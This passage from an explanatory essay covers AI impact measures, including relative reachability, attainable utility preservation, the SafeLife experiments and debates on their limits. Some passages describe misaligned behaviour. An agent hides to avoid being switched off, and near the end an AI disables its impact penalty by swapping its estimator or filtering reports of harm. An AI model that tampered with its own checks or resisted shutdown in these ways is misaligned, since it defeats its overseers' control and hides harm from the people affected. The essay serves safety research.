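where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γ = 1, this is the highest probability of ever reaching y.

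The simplest penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Its serious flaw is that any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one grid world, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push it into a corner, where it stays stuck, or to the side, where it can still move. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after either push, so both bring the maximum penalty, and it takes the shorter route, which jams the box in the corner.

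Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all the states:

d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(s_base; s) − R(s_now; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, s_base is the baseline state and s_now is the state the agent has brought about. The penalty counts only losses, so gaining access to new states adds nothing. Jamming the box in the corner puts more states out of reach than pushing it aside, so its penalty is higher.

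The robot with the box and the vase has four states. Suppose it can carry the box back but can't mend the vase, and let γ be 1. It can reach all four states from the starting state, and still can after delivering the box without breaking the vase, so the penalty is zero. After it breaks the vase it can reach only two, and the penalty is 0.5. Measured from the starting state, the average penalty is 0.01 for the careful plan, 0.20 for the hasty plan and 0.005 for standing idle. The careful plan is now best for any weight between about 0.05 and 190, whereas with total variation over all four outcomes no weight made it best. The designer has to include the vase in the description of the states but doesn't have to give it special treatment.

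This works so well because the delivery is reversible. If the robot drops the box down a chute and can't get it back, the delivery itself puts half the states out of reach. The suitable weights then lie between 0.1 and about 2. When a task's purpose is an irreversible change, the intended effect counts as impact again.

The measure can also give similar penalties to very different losses. In a room with 100 vases, breaking one makes half of all combinations of broken and intact vases unreachable, and breaking k makes a fraction 1 − 2⁻ᵏ unreachable. The penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and just under 1 for breaking all 100, so the last 99 add no more to the penalty than the first.

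### Which goals the agent can still achieve

Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a list of goals, called auxiliary goals. Each one is a reward function, and the penalty measures how much the agent's best possible score on each goal changes. With one goal for each of the 100 vases, breaking a single vase gives a penalty of 0.01 and breaking all of them gives 1. In the form used by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward for taking action a in state s is

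R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R is the task reward, n is the number of auxiliary goals, and ∅ is the "do nothing" action. Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest total discounted reward the agent could earn on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal.

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure based on many utility functions compares the value of the futures the AI expects. Turner's penalty compares how well the agent could do if it tried, so an option can count even if the agent will never use it.

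The goals can be random. Suppose each of the robot's four states gets a random reward between 0 and 1, and the robot moves to the best state it can reach and stays there. With the vase intact, it can reach all four states, and the highest of four random rewards averages 0.80. With the vase broken, it can reach only two, and the average is 0.67. Breaking the vase therefore lowers the robot's average reward by 0.13, even though the rewards were assigned without regard to the vase. A single random goal may not show this loss, because half the time the best state is one with a broken vase. The chance that none of five such goals shows it is about 3%.

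Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports that about five random goals were enough in a small grid world. He also explains why the penalty counts gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off will soon be unable to achieve anything. Hiding in the factory raises its abilities compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from hiding.

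Five grid worlds tested whether an agent would jam a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a delivery to somebody else. With rollouts and the last-step baseline, attainable utility preservation avoided all five mistakes. Relative reachability failed the off-switch and vase tests, but Turner notes that it would have passed them if it had used the same baseline and also penalized gains. The difference in results therefore came from those two choices, not from using goals instead of states.

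### The SafeLife experiment

In 2020, Turner and colleagues tested the method in SafeLife, whose boards have billions of possible states. They used a single auxiliary goal, which the software produced in three stages:

1. The agent acted at random for 100,000 steps while the software recorded what it saw.
2. A neural network learned to compress each view of the board into one number, and that number became the reward for the auxiliary goal.
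3. A second network spent a million steps learning how well the agent could pursue this goal from each position.

The agent then trained on the real task for 3.9 million steps on most boards, while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The researchers ran most conditions on four sets of eight boards, with three or five random seeds per set. The side-effect score was an earth mover's distance between the green patterns with and without the agent. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

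| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, static board | 28% | Higher |
| Creation, static board with more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Creation, with spawners | 39% | 111% |
| Removal, static board | About 75% | About the same |

The result with spawners is the most impressive. A simpler penalty, for every cell that differed from the starting state, usually left the agent with no reward there. But on two of the static boards, this simpler penalty prevented more damage than attainable utility preservation, though the agent got somewhat less reward. Turner and colleagues point out that on a static board the simpler penalty closely matches the side-effect score. None of the agents was penalized for changing the probabilities of future states, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a penalty would have done better or worse.

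It remains unclear why the method succeeded. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying patterns makes most goals harder to achieve, which would explain why one auxiliary goal is enough. But using four or eight goals gave worse results, whereas adding goals had helped in the grid worlds. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task faster, which would explain the higher rewards but would not be evidence about impact. A less structured auxiliary goal, a random combination of the squares in view, had little effect on three of the four tasks but reduced side effects by 48% on the board with spawners.

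The tests used the same boards as training. In a separate set of runs on the easy creation task, some agents had a new board in every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of boards, but stayed below those of agents without a penalty. At a penalty weight of 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving.

The agents were small neural networks that played one game. Five years later, in 2025, *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* argued that impact measures still worked only in fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require observing the state, and an agent in an open-ended environment can observe only part of it. In 2026, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* applied the same form of penalty to language-model agents, replacing the auxiliary goals with scores from other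 models.

### Harm that leaves the agent's options intact

These measures still need a baseline. Turner told AXRP (2021) that a good "do nothing" policy should keep the agent able to pursue whatever goal its designers later decide on. Some environments have no such policy, such as a branching maze where the agent must keep moving forward and every step closes off options.

They also need a suitable set of goals. If the robot's goals concern only the box, breaking the vase brings no penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that designers could choose goals that reflect how much they value different side effects. But those goals would then have to be right in every situation the agent might meet, which was the original problem with specifying an objective. Turner hopes that rough goals will be enough, because damage to one ability usually damages others.

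That hope fails for damage the agent's own goals don't reflect. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that don't change its scores on the auxiliary goals. In SafeLife, the auxiliary goal depended on a window of 25 by 25 squares around the agent. If an agent damaged something beyond the window and never went back, its score wouldn't change. A factory robot's score could also stay the same if it poisoned a lake it never visited. A comparison of state probabilities would count the poisoned lake, as long as the description of the states included it.

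Harm close by can also escape the penalty. Suppose a robot can pick up the only key to a room whenever it likes. Taking the key hardly changes what the robot could achieve, since the robot could have taken it a moment later anyway, but the owner can no longer get in. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) distinguishes these methods, which protect the agent's own options, from its own method, which first limits harm to another party and then lets the agent pursue its objective within that limit.

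In the interview, Filan asked Turner why the penalty doesn't measure the person's abilities, since the person is the one who loses the vase. Turner answered that designers know which actions a robot can take, but a person's possible actions are hard to define. If people can still correct the robot, preserving the robot's ability to do the right thing also protects them to some extent. The method therefore depends on the robot accepting correction. Turner thought the penalty could help with off switches but did little to stop an agent from manipulating people, except where manipulation was a way of gaining power.

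### Neutral, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that it is hard for an impact measure to be neutral, safe, and useful at once. A neutral measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophic plan, and a useful one leaves the AI able to do things people want. Any two of these properties are easy to combine. For example, a measure that penalizes every action except doing nothing by more than the greatest possible reward is neutral and safe, but it isn't useful because the AI never acts.

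Total variation illustrates the conflict. Suppose one plan raises the probability of a cure for a disease from 0.01 to 0.40, and another raises the probability of a deadly epidemic by the same amount. Both plans score 0.39. A penalty large enough to deter the AI from the epidemic plan, whatever it could gain, will also deter it from the cure plan unless the designer makes an exception for the cure. Shah regarded the claim as a strong intuition, not a proof. In one of his examples, an AI designs a robot to care for elderly people, but the design might also help someone build a dangerous AI.

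Turner replied that people had been too quick to call problems with impact measures impossible, and that researchers had spent very little time on making his method less restrictive. His proposal also gives a reason to think that catastrophes differ from cures in a way that doesn't depend on human values, because an AI usually has to gain a great deal of power to cause a catastrophe. This would help with an AI that takes over the world, but less with the epidemic if a single small release could start it.

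Krakovna largely agreed with Shah, but didn't think neutrality was essential. Designers can put information about human preferences into the description of the world, or into the weights on different options. She was unsure whether this would be easier than teaching an AI human values directly, but she saw an advantage in having a separate term for low impact, which people could inspect more easily than a single learned objective.

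A reader of Turner's post raised the same doubt, that the measure may add little safety if an AI must learn human values to measure impact. Another reader answered that errors may matter less in a penalty than in an objective. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong objective may push the world to an extreme where the error is disastrous, but a penalty with slightly wrong goals may still discourage most large changes. This reply is plausible when the goals are only slightly wrong, but it doesn't cover a goal that is missing altogether, such as the one concerning the vase.

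### Many small impacts

By 2021, Turner had become less hopeful about impact measures for very capable AI, partly because of competition. Even if designers had a setting that reliably limited an AI's impact, firms would be tempted to raise the limit a little to get more done. If 20 firms choose their limits independently, and each has a 5% chance of setting it dangerously high, the chance that at least one does so is 64%.

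The combined impact that worried Armstrong and Levinstein can build up even if every AI stays within its limit. If each of 1,000 AIs independently adds a 0.001 chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%. To keep the total below 1%, each could add only about 0.00001. A safe limit for one AI therefore depends on how many others there will be, which its designer may not know.

The problem is worse for effects with a threshold. Suppose 100 AI-run plants each release one unit of waste into a river, and the fish die if the total exceeds 60. If any one plant stopped, the total would be 99 and the fish would still die, so each plant's measured impact on the fish is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein's remedy, making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, doesn't help, because a single plant on an otherwise clean river releases only one unit, the fish survive, and its measured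 impact is still zero. A regulator could detect the damage by comparing the river with all 100 plants to the river with none, but no plant could lower that combined impact score by changing only its own behaviour.

Armstrong and Levinstein call their remedy a patch for one problem. They warn that a designer who keeps patching an idea stops when nobody can think of another flaw, which may happen long before the idea is safe.

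### An AI that changes its own estimates

Armstrong and Levinstein also consider whether an AI that can modify itself would tamper with its estimator, the part that produces the probabilities for its penalty. One argument is that it wouldn't, since an AI committed to low impact would make sure its later versions had low impact too. They don't find this argument fully reassuring, because it depends on exactly how the designers define the penalty.

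Suppose a drastic plan earns a task reward of 1 and has a total variation of 0.9, and μ is 2. The plan scores 1 − 2 × 0.9 = −0.8, so the AI rejects it. But suppose the AI could first replace its estimator with one that always outputs zero. If the penalty is calculated from the output of whichever estimator is installed, the plan scores 1. If the AI instead uses the original estimator to evaluate the whole plan in advance, including the replacement, the score stays at −0.8.

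A penalty recalculated at every step is more vulnerable to the AI replacing the estimator. Rollouts under the inaction policy assume that the AI does nothing after the current step, so the step that replaces the estimator may look almost harmless. The new estimator then gives every later step a penalty of zero.

Armstrong and Levinstein therefore want to define the estimator abstractly, as a particular calculation rather than the output of a particular box, because an AI can always tamper with a box. But they admit that designers may not know how the AI represents this definition internally, especially if it also estimates probabilities somewhere else. The estimator's data are also vulnerable. If software prepares the AI's observations before the estimator uses them, the AI could alter that software so that reports of a poisoned river never reach the estimator.
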